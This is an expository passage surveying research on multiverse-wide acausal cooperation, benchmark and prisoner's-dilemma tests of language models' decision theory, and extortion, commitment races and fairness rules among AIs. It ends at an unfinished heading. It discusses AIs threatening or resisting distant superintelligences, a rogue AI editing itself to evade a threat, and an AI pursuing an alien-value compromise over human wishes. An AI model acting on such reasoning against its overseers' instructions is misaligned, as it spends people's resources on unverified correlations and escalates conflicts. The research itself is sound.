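1. The universe is large enough to contain a great many agents who think about decisions much as we do.
2. An agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose, and this evidence is a reason for acting.
3. Agents who decide in the same way can want different things. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, whatever they are. Even sadists who played the donation game for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as anybody else.
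4. The agents care about what happens in places they can't reach.

Agents must also have something to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. An art lover lives in a fascinating world full of misery and could relieve the misery with little loss to the art. If the two reason alike, each has reason to expect that being generous means the other will be too.

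### Helping agents who can't help back

In trade by prediction or proof, each side has to work out how a particular partner decides. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the Foundational Research Institute's successor, explains that multiverse-wide cooperation doesn't require this. An agent's own decision already serves as a prediction of what everyone who reasons the same way will do. People could therefore take part today, without the computing power to simulate anyone.

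Agents also don't need to be helped by the same agents they help. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players who don't know their positions. Each can give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player who helped them, so even repeating the game would give a causal agent no reason to be generous. But a player who gives can expect that the previous player, who faced the same choice, probably gave too.

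An agent should therefore help whichever cooperators it can help most easily, including those who could never do anything for it. Oesterheld would exclude only agents who don't cooperate in this way. A stricter rule, such as helping only the strong, would be evidence that others follow strict rules too. Pretending to help is useless because nobody is watching and it would be evidence that others are pretending too.

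### How much correlation it takes

In an invented example, A wants there to be knowledge and B wants there to be happiness, each anywhere in the universe. Both face the same three decisions in their own regions. Each time, an agent can produce 10 units of what it wants itself or a different amount of what the other wants:

| Decision | For its own values | For the other's values |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 |
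| Second | 10 | 12 |
| Third | 10 | 5 |

If both always serve themselves, each gets 30 units in total. If both always serve the other, each gets 47. If both maximise the sum of knowledge and happiness, they help each other in the first two decisions and themselves in the third, and each gets 52.

These totals assume that B is certain to do what A does. Let *d* be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, minus the probability that B cooperates if A doesn't. Oesterheld shows that in an exchange between two agents, helping is worthwhile only if the benefit to the other, multiplied by *d*, exceeds the cost to oneself. If their choices match 80% of the time, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the help has to be worth at least five-thirds of what it costs. A's expected gain, compared with always serving itself, is then as follows:

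| *d* | A helps in the first two decisions | A helps only in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 13.6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −3.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −11.6 | −4 |

As the correlation weakens, A should first stop helping in the second decision, and then stop helping altogether once *d* is below one-third. In effect, A should count a unit of happiness as worth *d* units of knowledge.

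Oesterheld's argument relies on weak correlations with many agents, because no alien is likely to reason so much like a human that their choices match 80% of the time. Even if 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, there may be a billion who do. If our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

When there are many agents, A's own sacrifice is negligible, but its decision still depends on how its choice correlates with theirs. Suppose a billion agents share A's values, a billion share B's, and all of them face the first decision. If A helps, each becomes one percentage point more likely to help the other side. Ten million more agents on B's side then produce 300 million units of knowledge, while ten million more on A's side give up 100 million, so A should help. But if A's choice makes agents who share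 its values five points more likely to help, and the others only one point, A's side gives up 500 million units and gains only 300 million, so A should keep to its own values.

The argument therefore depends on whether we correlate about as strongly with agents who have different values as with those who share ours. Oesterheld points out that evidential decision theory is compatible with almost any goal, and that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. This makes it plausible that correlations extend across values, but doesn't show that they are equally strong. Oesterheld also leaves open whether cooperators would form clusters with agents more like themselves.

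Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many of them. There is also a limit to how common such relationships can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C.

### Choosing the weights

Adding up knowledge and happiness was easy because the example measured both in units, but real goals have no common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change what the agent does, but it makes the agent count a hundred times as much when its utilities are added to another agent's.

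If everyone likes one plan at least as much as another, a reasonable compromise should rank it at least as high. According to a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, any compromise that meets this condition maximises some weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which Oesterheld calls the compromise utility function. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so an agent could even put all the weight on itself and still meet the condition.

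The agents do best if they all use the same weights. Suppose A can produce three more units of happiness by giving up one unit of knowledge, and B can produce one more unit of knowledge by giving up two units of happiness. If both make these changes, total knowledge stays the same and total happiness rises by one unit. Johannes Treutlein modeled the idea mathematically in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* and proved that different weights always leave some improvement of this kind unused, as long as each agent can shift smoothly between goals.

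One simple way to set the weights is to rescale every agent's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never joined. If a beggar and a millionaire get equal weight, the millionaire gives up half a fortune and receives almost nothing. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give every participant the same expected gain, and considers it promising to rescale utilities so that they all vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes.

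Treutlein found that this method can also leave someone worse off. In the counterexample, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3, but the second has no way to benefit the first. The two players' utilities vary equally, so the compromise requires the first player to make the sacrifice for nothing in return, and a rational agent would refuse to join.

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome directly, as in bargaining, and working out the weights afterwards. The model's main example has two agents. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Every unit that either spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so *x* units that one of them spends on it are worth √(2*x*) to him. The Nash bargaining solution tells each to spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's:

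| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each serves only their own goal | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 11.3 | 3.85 |

Bob gives away nearly two-thirds of his resources and is still better off, because the first units Alice spends on his goal advance it more than the last units he would have spent on it himself.

Treutlein hopes that distant agents in multiverse-wide cooperation, who never actually bargain, will find the same fair rule if they look for one. One candidate is the Nash solution, which follows from a few plausible axioms, but rival solutions also have axioms behind them. Treutlein also proved that any outcome that is better for everyone than acting alone can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their choices as evidence, so requiring that nobody wants to deviate doesn't single out one division.

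The compromise may also break up, because under the Nash solution a group of agents can sometimes do better by leaving and cooperating only among themselves. If the agents' contributions add up, there is always some compromise that no group wants to leave, provided that a departing group expects the least favourable response from the others, short of threats. If the others would go back to serving themselves instead, there may be no such compromise.

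The gains also depend on how common each agent thinks the other kind is. With square-root returns like Bob's, if both sides halve their estimates, each can expect roughly a quarter of the original gains, because each offers less and expects fewer partners. Logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, make cooperation more robust.

Agents may want different weights once they learn more about their situations. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each control a cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Both machines will make the same flavour, but nobody knows which. Each agent can send itself one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. If they settle on equal weights today, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour. Counting a unit of cake as worth 2 to the agent who prefers it and 1 to the other, and taking the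 two flavours as equally likely, each agent expects:

- 2.2 if they follow this plan;
- 1.8 if each always sends cake to the other;
- 1.5 if each keeps its own.

But if the machines turn out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and will want to renegotiate. The plan works only if both agents are updateless, like the AIs that bargain across possible worlds, or if they commit before they learn which flavour the machines make. Oesterheld expects this to be a smaller problem in practice, because nobody will learn enough about the whole universe to know whether they gained from the deal.

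### Objections to the argument

Causal decision theorists reject the second premise. Nothing we do affects distant agents, so on this view we give something up by helping them and get nothing in return. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. A causal agent might commit in advance to cooperating with its future copies, but it would still have no reason to cooperate with strangers who already exist.

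Treutlein mentions a possible wager in which a person who gives evidential decision theory some chance of being right might cooperate anyway, because so much more is at stake if the theory is right. This could persuade someone who is undecided and willing to compare stakes across theories, but someone convinced of causal decision theory will reply that the additional stakes do not exist.

Another worry is that distant agents have different information and power. If everybody in the line of players who pass on $5 knows their position, the first player has nobody behind them and keeps the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, as does everyone after them. Oesterheld tells a similar story about an advanced civilisation whose leader's advisers want to destroy a primitive neighbour and take its resources. The leader has a reason to refuse if some stronger civilisation might be facing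 the same decision about them. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest of all would need to be updateless to have that reason. But even a singleton that knows it has no rivals within reach can hardly know how it ranks among civilisations it can't see.

Differences between agents also make it harder to avoid modelling them. CLR says multiverse-wide cooperation is clearly distinct from acausal trade because it requires no reasoning about other agents' decision procedures, but Treutlein sees no principled distinction. If a distant agent resembles us but is in a different situation, we have to work out what our choice implies about its choice, while it tries to do the same about us. This brings back the problem of predictors that predict each other. CLR's description fits near-copies in near-identical situations, but multiverse-wide cooperation is meant for agents with different goals and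 opportunities.

We also don't know what distant agents want. CLR suggests starting with the values we can observe on Earth, since parts of the universe are probably similar. Oesterheld would add what biology and the study of cultures imply about evolved beings in general. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that a future designed without one small part of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might be nearly worthless to us. If alien values are equally fragile, a rough guess about them could do no good. Oesterheld replies that we don't need to please any one species. A guess that misses one species will probably suit another if evolved values are spread fairly evenly over a range, but most guesses will please nobody if those values form small clusters with wide gaps between them. We have seen only one planet's values, so it is hard to tell which is the case.

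Another problem is that an infinite universe may already contain infinite amounts of good and bad, which no choice can increase. CLR replies that this would undermine any ethics that adds up consequences, with or without distant cooperation, and hopes that someone will solve the problem.

### Which values an AI should advance

Oesterheld draws fairly modest conclusions for people today. Someone who persuades their society to care more about suffering and less about nature should expect people elsewhere in the multiverse to be pushing the other way, so both would do better to promote concerns they share. Helping two quarrelling groups cooperate also becomes worthwhile, even for someone who doesn't care about either, if distant cooperators share those groups' values.

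Oesterheld concludes that a superintelligence should advance the compromise between all the cooperators' values, because one that served only human wishes might disappoint distant cooperators. He imagines happy, law-abiding, art-loving aliens who kill or enslave trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Many humans who care about aliens at all would judge this civilisation harshly, and cooperators elsewhere might judge us the same way if we go on mistreating animals. If full control of the AI fails, a more limited aim is to prevent outcomes that almost every value system regards as terrible, such as war and mass suffering.

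Designers could try to program the compromise directly, by having the AI identify distant cooperators in its model of the world and combine their goals. This resembles CEV extended to many more beings. But if the argument for multiverse-wide cooperation is wrong, such an AI would spend our resources on aliens and get nothing back. Oesterheld thought it safer to give the AI human values and a sound decision theory, and let it work out the compromise itself. The AI could then correct our mistakes, and stop cooperating if it found that nobody else existed. An AI that used causal decision theory would never start cooperating this way, so Oesterheld thought research on AIs' decision theories might be among the most effective ways to do good.

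Giving the AI the right values would still matter, even if any AI with the right decision theory would adopt the same compromise whether its original goal was human welfare or paperclips, because the original goals help determine the compromise. If there are *m* equally powerful civilisations, each one's choice of values for its AI has about 1/*m* of the influence over all *m* AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one.

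An AI that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from multiverse-wide cooperation. Oesterheld's example is a species called the Namuhs, who reason very well about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs, whose bodies can't exist under our laws of physics. We can't do anything that would improve their world by their standards, so they have no reason to help us, even if their decisions could. The same is true of a paperclip maximiser that values only the paperclips it makes itself, which is why Bostrom wanted to add a desire for distant cookies.

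In 2023 Lukas Finnveden considered the possibility that the distant partners are AIs. CLR's *Overview* of research on the subject lists texts from that year such as *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?*. In terms of the earlier example, the first question is about the size of *d*. Someone deciding today has a human brain and little time, unlike a superintelligence, so our choices may correlate much more closely with those of other evolved beings than with those of AIs. The second question matters because correlation is useless if we can't tell what the AIs want or can't provide it. The list runs to 2025, but CLR no longer counts the subject among its research priorities.

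### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and others built DTBench, a benchmark that tests how AI systems reason about these problems. It includes 407 questions with right answers about what different decision theories recommend. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing scores 40% and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%. A separate set of questions covers a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box. Oesterheld and his coauthors found in 2024 that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to take one box.

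*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the combination that functional decision theory recommends. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) But both decision problems and their answers are famous, so a model may repeat what it has read without acting on it in an unfamiliar situation.

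A better test for multiverse-wide cooperation is to vary how similar the other player is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved as follows:

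- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They began to cooperate every time at somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even against a player that was 100% similar. It tended to treat the other player's choice as outside its control, as a causal decision theorist would.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.
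- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The six models' behaviour makes sense if they read the score as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold for cooperating is 75% if a player who doesn't match their choice always does the opposite. Most models that reasoned this way assumed instead that such a player would always defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The models' written reasoning was mainly about getting the best result for themselves and rarely about the common good. They appealed to superrationality more often as the score rose, in up to 96% of cases.

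The models were much worse at judging whether the similarity score was meaningful. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised this as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models also rated one another as very similar after reading one another's reasoning on an extremely hard exam, although their answers often differed. An AI that made the same mistake about aliens would give away resources because it believed in a correlation that didn't exist.

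Cooperation also fell when there were more than two players, or when the researchers described the score as measuring differences instead of similarities. The second result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that these models were following a decision theory, since the two descriptions give the same information.

Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Training can push models the other way. In an experiment described on LessWrong, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that had cooperated, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The model answered each problem 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by how well it would do on average against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Under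 this method, a defecting answer can never score below average, because it gains from every cooperating answer and loses nothing to the defecting ones.

After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On 130 of DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The training rewarded only moves in a game, yet it changed what the model said about philosophy. The researchers chose a setup that would show the effect with few resources, and they expect it to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training. If it does occur there, a company that trains AIs to compete with one another could unintentionally produce a superintelligence that sees no reason to cooperate with distant minds.

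## Agents that refuse extortion

An AI can gain from cooperating with distant minds only if it cares what happens where they live, but hostile minds can then threaten what it cares about. Writers around MIRI hoped that the right decision theory would protect the AI from such threats. If others could predict that it would never give in, they would have no reason to threaten it. Yudkowsky relied on the same idea when he advised readers of Roko's post to ignore all such blackmail.

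### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about their own money. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
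| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Alice is a causal reasoner who can't commit herself in advance, her threat is empty, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. To make the threat credible, she has to commit before he decides, perhaps by setting a timer that presses the button unless his payment arrives.

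Suppose Bob is a causal reasoner who thinks Alice will press the button with probability *e*. Refusing costs him $10,000 × *e* on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he pays whenever *e* is above 10%. He might still refuse if other people were watching, since giving in could invite more threats. Baumann thinks this is a good reason for the United States not to pay ransoms to terrorists. But that reason doesn't apply to a single encounter that nobody else will hear about.

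Before Alice commits to a threat, she considers how likely Bob is to pay. If he pays with probability *p*, her expected gain is $1,000 × *p* and her expected loss is $500 × (1 − *p*), so the threat is worthwhile only if *p* is more than one-third. She threatens Bob if she expects him to pay as soon as a threat is credible, but if she expects him to refuse, she leaves him alone and he keeps his $10,000.

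Bob is less protected when carrying out a threat costs Alice little. If pressing the button cost her $1, she would threaten anyone she thought had more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of paying, so Bob would have to convince her that he was more than 99.9% certain to refuse. A distant superintelligence with galaxies of computers might be able to torture simulated people using almost none of its resources.

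Bob could make the threat more expensive by preparing a counterthreat. Baumann imagines giving him a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, so making it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 71% chance that he will pay. But Bob now stands to lose $11,000, and other people may not be able to tell his preparations from those of someone planning extortion.

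### Blackmail in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a harsher case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, notifies the victim by letter and publishes the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

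Causal and evidential agents both pay, because by then the program is running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails them. A functional agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer to such a letter. If it paid, she would start the program and the agent would lose $1,000, but if it refused, she would predict this and never start the program. The agent therefore refuses, so she doesn't blackmail it.

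A less accurate blackmailer will sometimes threaten an agent that refuses. If she does so with probability *e*, refusing costs the agent $1,000,000 × *e* on average, while an agent that pays always loses $1,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900, so a functional agent refuses even when it is holding a letter that she sent by mistake. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, and it pays. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

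So functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat only when the chance of a mistaken threat is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. For Bob, that means less than 10%.

Evidential agents have a further weakness, which matters because Oesterheld's case for multiverse-wide cooperation relies on treating one's choices as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

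- There are no termites, and the owner will pay on reading the letter.
- There are termites, and the owner will refuse.

For an owner who has received the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents both refuse. Paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, and if the chance of termites is *t*, an owner who would pay loses $1,000,000 × *t* + $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average, while an owner who would refuse loses only $1,000,000 × *t*.

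The predictor only arranges for payment to be good news, without threatening anyone. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the victim is an AI that trades stocks, and the sender is a researcher with access to its source code. A distant superintelligence that could predict an evidential AI might exploit it in the same way.

### Whether refusing is rational

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, and published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who is certain never to face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He argues that the victim has already been blackmailed and can't change that, so it is irrelevant that people who refuse are blackmailed less often. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement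 from premises the other accepts. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein later published a version of functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents using functional decision theory do better. Among people who have received a letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. Refusers come out ahead only if the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer considered. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably make this broader comparison, but adds that the result would still depend on the agents' surroundings, because somebody might punish agents for using functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents could be punished for using any decision theory. They claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides,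 and concede that they have no formal definition of fairness.

Another critic, the philosopher William MacAskill, accepts in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it may sometimes be best to be the kind of agent that follows the theory. But he argues that this doesn't make it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived. As with Newcomb's problem, this objection matters less to people designing an AI.

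Schwarz suggests that designers may not need a new decision theory to build agents that refuse blackmail. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, so blackmailers would leave it alone too. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* instead treats refusal as the product of one systematic rule, rather than as one of many useful forms of irrationality. If blackmailers make mistakes often enough, a functional agent starts giving in, while a proud one may go on refusing even when this does it great harm.

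To evaluate a choice it won't make, an agent using functional decision theory has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Schwarz objects that there is no good account of what would follow from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the theory still lacks a general method for working this out.

One defender tries to make refusal more intuitive by supposing that the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them. A victim who is almost certain to refuse can conclude from receiving the letter that it must be the simulation, since the real victim would never receive one. Refusing then protects the real victim, so even a causal agent would refuse if it cared about its original. But the argument works only for agents that were already almost certain to refuse. A causal agent that gives itself even a 1% chance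 of being real should pay, because refusing would mean an expected loss of $10,000 to save less than $1,000.

### Telling threats from trades

An AI that refuses threats but accepts trades must be able to tell them apart, and it can't do so from the payoffs alone. Bob and Alice are both better off if he pays her not to press the button than if she presses it, just as a buyer and a seller are both better off with a sale than without one. Baumann distinguishes threats from trades by comparing what happens with a default, which might be what each party would do if they simply pursued their own interests. By default, Alice would leave the button alone, so she is threatening Bob. If pressing it earned her $500, she would press it by default, and asking Bob for $1,000 not to press it would be an offer of trade.

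The default is often debatable. Baumann's example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist would by default walk past, so the punishment is technically extortion, yet most people benefit from the law and regard it as legitimate. Nelson's promise to switch off a simulated AI is just as hard to classify. It is a threat if the simulation would otherwise have kept running, but an offer if nobody would otherwise have created the simulation, since the AI then gains a chance to finish its calculation.

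Refusing can also be a way to extort. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A causal responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. Arbital's page on the *ultimatum game* points out that a responder using a logical decision theory can do much better against a causal proposer who predicts it accurately. The responder rejects anything below $9, so the proposer, foreseeing this, offers $9. This is the same stubbornness that protects Bob from Alice. If both players in the ultimatum game are equally stubborn, it isn't clear who should back down.

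### Committing first

A threatener can also be stubborn. The mechanical blackmailer starts her program only if she expects payment, but someone else might threaten everyone regardless. Refusing would not make this person's threats less likely, so an agent following functional decision theory would pay. Alice therefore has a reason to become this kind of threatener. Baumann finds no obvious solution even if Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code. Alice might foresee Bob's refusal and give up, or Bob might foresee Alice's commitment and pay.

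It may even help to be the worse predictor, because a player whose commitments are visible to the other side can use them to force its hand. (The rogue AI that modifies itself so that it can't understand Nelson's threat is trying something similar.)

One reply is that the right response to a stubborn opponent depends on how it became stubborn. Arbital's page considers a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9. If somebody designed it that way, a proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then gets an average of at most $4.95, so its designer would have done better to program it to accept $5. If nobody designed it that way, the proposer should offer the $9 and keep what is left, as a farmer would accept a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The distinction is sensible, but an AI would find it hard to apply to a superintelligence it can't observe, which might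 have evolved to be vengeful or might have made itself vengeful for profit.

Since each side does better if the other adapts to it, both have a reason to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same time, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He called agents that look only at consequences both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to anyone whose threats are credible.

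An agent commits "first" if it does so before it learns or works out what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time, so AIs that never communicate can still race. An AI that thinks for longer will choose better commitments, but it may discover a rival's commitment in the process and have reason to adapt to it. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so an AI has an incentive to do it early, while it still understands very little.

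In Kokotajlo's example, two young AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

The disagreement behind such a war could be tiny. In the earlier bargain, where a friendly AI and a paperclipper each win half of the possible worlds, the friendly AI gets 36.92% of every world under the Nash solution and 36.96% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

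Kokotajlo considers the objection that any AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would be too foolish to be dangerous. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. Damaging fights are fairly rare among humans, but humans can't edit their own code to bind themselves for life, and can usually retaliate against bullies. Yudkowsky has been more optimistic that superintelligences would avoid races to commit, and in April 2025 a LessWrong contributor argued that they could easily solve the whole problem. One researcher has proposed a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can see what the other plans and withdraw. This might work between AIs that can communicate, but distant AIs couldn't watch each other during the delay. The proposal could also start new races.

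Updateless reasoning might also discourage the threatener. Baumann suggests that an updateless Alice could judge a policy of extortion as if she didn't yet know whether she would be making threats or receiving them. If her decisions correlate strongly with those of other potential threateners, then under this policy she gains $1,000 as the threatener and loses $1,000 as the victim when the victim pays, and she loses in both roles when the victim refuses, so she would do better never to threaten anyone. But this depends on her prior, and a superintelligence that had always expected to be the strongest would have little reason to imagine itself as the victim.

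### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because each treats any excessive demand as an attack. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a milder response in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two agents, A and B, play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If they always cooperate, each gets 12 in total, and if they always defect, each gets 8. A thinks 12 each is fair, while B thinks B should get 13 and A 11.

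If A accepts B's terms, it rewards B for having a self-serving idea of fairness. If A refuses to cooperate, both get 8. Yudkowsky would have A accept a third arrangement that gives A 10 and B 11. A does worse than it would on B's terms, but B gets less than the 12 it would get under A's idea of fairness, so B gains nothing by insisting. An agent can accept increasingly unfair deals as long as each less fair deal also leaves the other side worse off.

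In the ultimatum game, the responder can get the same effect by refusing at random. Suppose it thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. If it accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to offer $5. In general, the responder accepts with a probability just under $5 divided by what the proposer would keep. The table compares this rule with the acceptance rates in an experiment that Arbital cites:

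| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Responder's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very low offers much more harshly than the rule does. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that a gentle response is useful because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. The rule would also prevent the war between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky AIs. If the friendly AI asked for 36.96% of every world and the paperclipper thought 36.92% was fair, the paperclipper would still accept about 99.7% of the time.

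The same approach lets Bob give in occasionally without encouraging threats. Alice profits from threatening him only if he pays more than one-third of the time, so he can pay slightly less often than that. If she threatens him by mistake, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. But if carrying out the threat would cost Alice only $1, he can't pay even once in a thousand times, so the rule helps him least against threats that are cheap to carry out.

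Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute suggested a less wasteful alternative, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If the responder thinks an even split is fair and the proposer thinks $6 and $4, the proposer gets $5, the responder gets $4 and $1 goes to waste. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer gets about the same on average, but the responder gets only $3.33. But under Armstrong's rule, the proposer gets $5 whatever it says the responder deserves, so it has no reason to be generous and can threaten to say the responder deserves nothing without reducing its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposer loses at least a little whenever it reduces the responder's share.

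Neither version explains where the idea of fairness comes from. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution that supplies the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 attempt to formalise his rule, also starts by giving each player a set of outcomes that the player considers fair. According to Arbital's page, nobody has derived the rule from basic principles of rational choice.

### The ROSE value

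In 2022 the LessWrong contributor Diffractor tried to define a fair outcome that threats would not distort. Threats do distort the outcome under an older rule, the CoCo value. For two players who can pay each other, this rule first finds the outcome in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. It then divides equally whatever they would gain by cooperating instead. In the first outcome, Alice presses her button, leaving her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Cooperating would preserve the full $20,000, a gain of $10,500. Each gets half of this gain, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. Alice would get even more if her button were more destructive.

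Diffractor's ROSE value averages each player's payoffs from two imaginary games, with a different player going first in each. The first player chooses an action and pays the second just enough to respond in the way that maximises their combined payoff. The second player does whatever is best for itself and never harms the first out of spite. Any value left over goes to the second player.

Alice gains nothing from her button under this rule. When she goes first and doesn't press it, she has to let Bob keep the $10,000 he already has, so she can claim at most $10,000 of the $20,000 total. If she presses it, she can claim only $9,500. When Bob goes first, Alice won't press the button, because it would cost her $500. Each therefore ends up with $10,000.

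But this result holds only for a button that Alice presses regardless of what Bob does. Suppose she can also commit to pressing it unless he pays her $1,000. If she goes first, Bob's best response is to pay and keep $9,000, so she can claim $11,000. She still gets $10,000 when he goes first, so she averages $10,500. If she demanded nearly everything he owned, she would average almost $15,000, slightly more than the CoCo value gives her.

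Diffractor knew about this problem. A player's gain from a conditional threat is proportional to what it demands, not to the harm it could do, so inventing a worse punishment doesn't automatically help. That is an improvement, but extortion normally takes this conditional form. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids the difficulty, though a lot of work remained. One reader doubted that bargainers should ignore all conditional threats. If a burglar plans to steal your gold, your promise to defend it is also a conditional threat, and a reasonable rule should let it work.

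Even a perfect rule would not end disputes about fairness. Some games have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor could only suggest bargaining again over which one to use. A distant AI might also prefer a different rule. Yudkowsky's probabilistic refusals would then limit the damage if both sides used them.

### When a refusal fails

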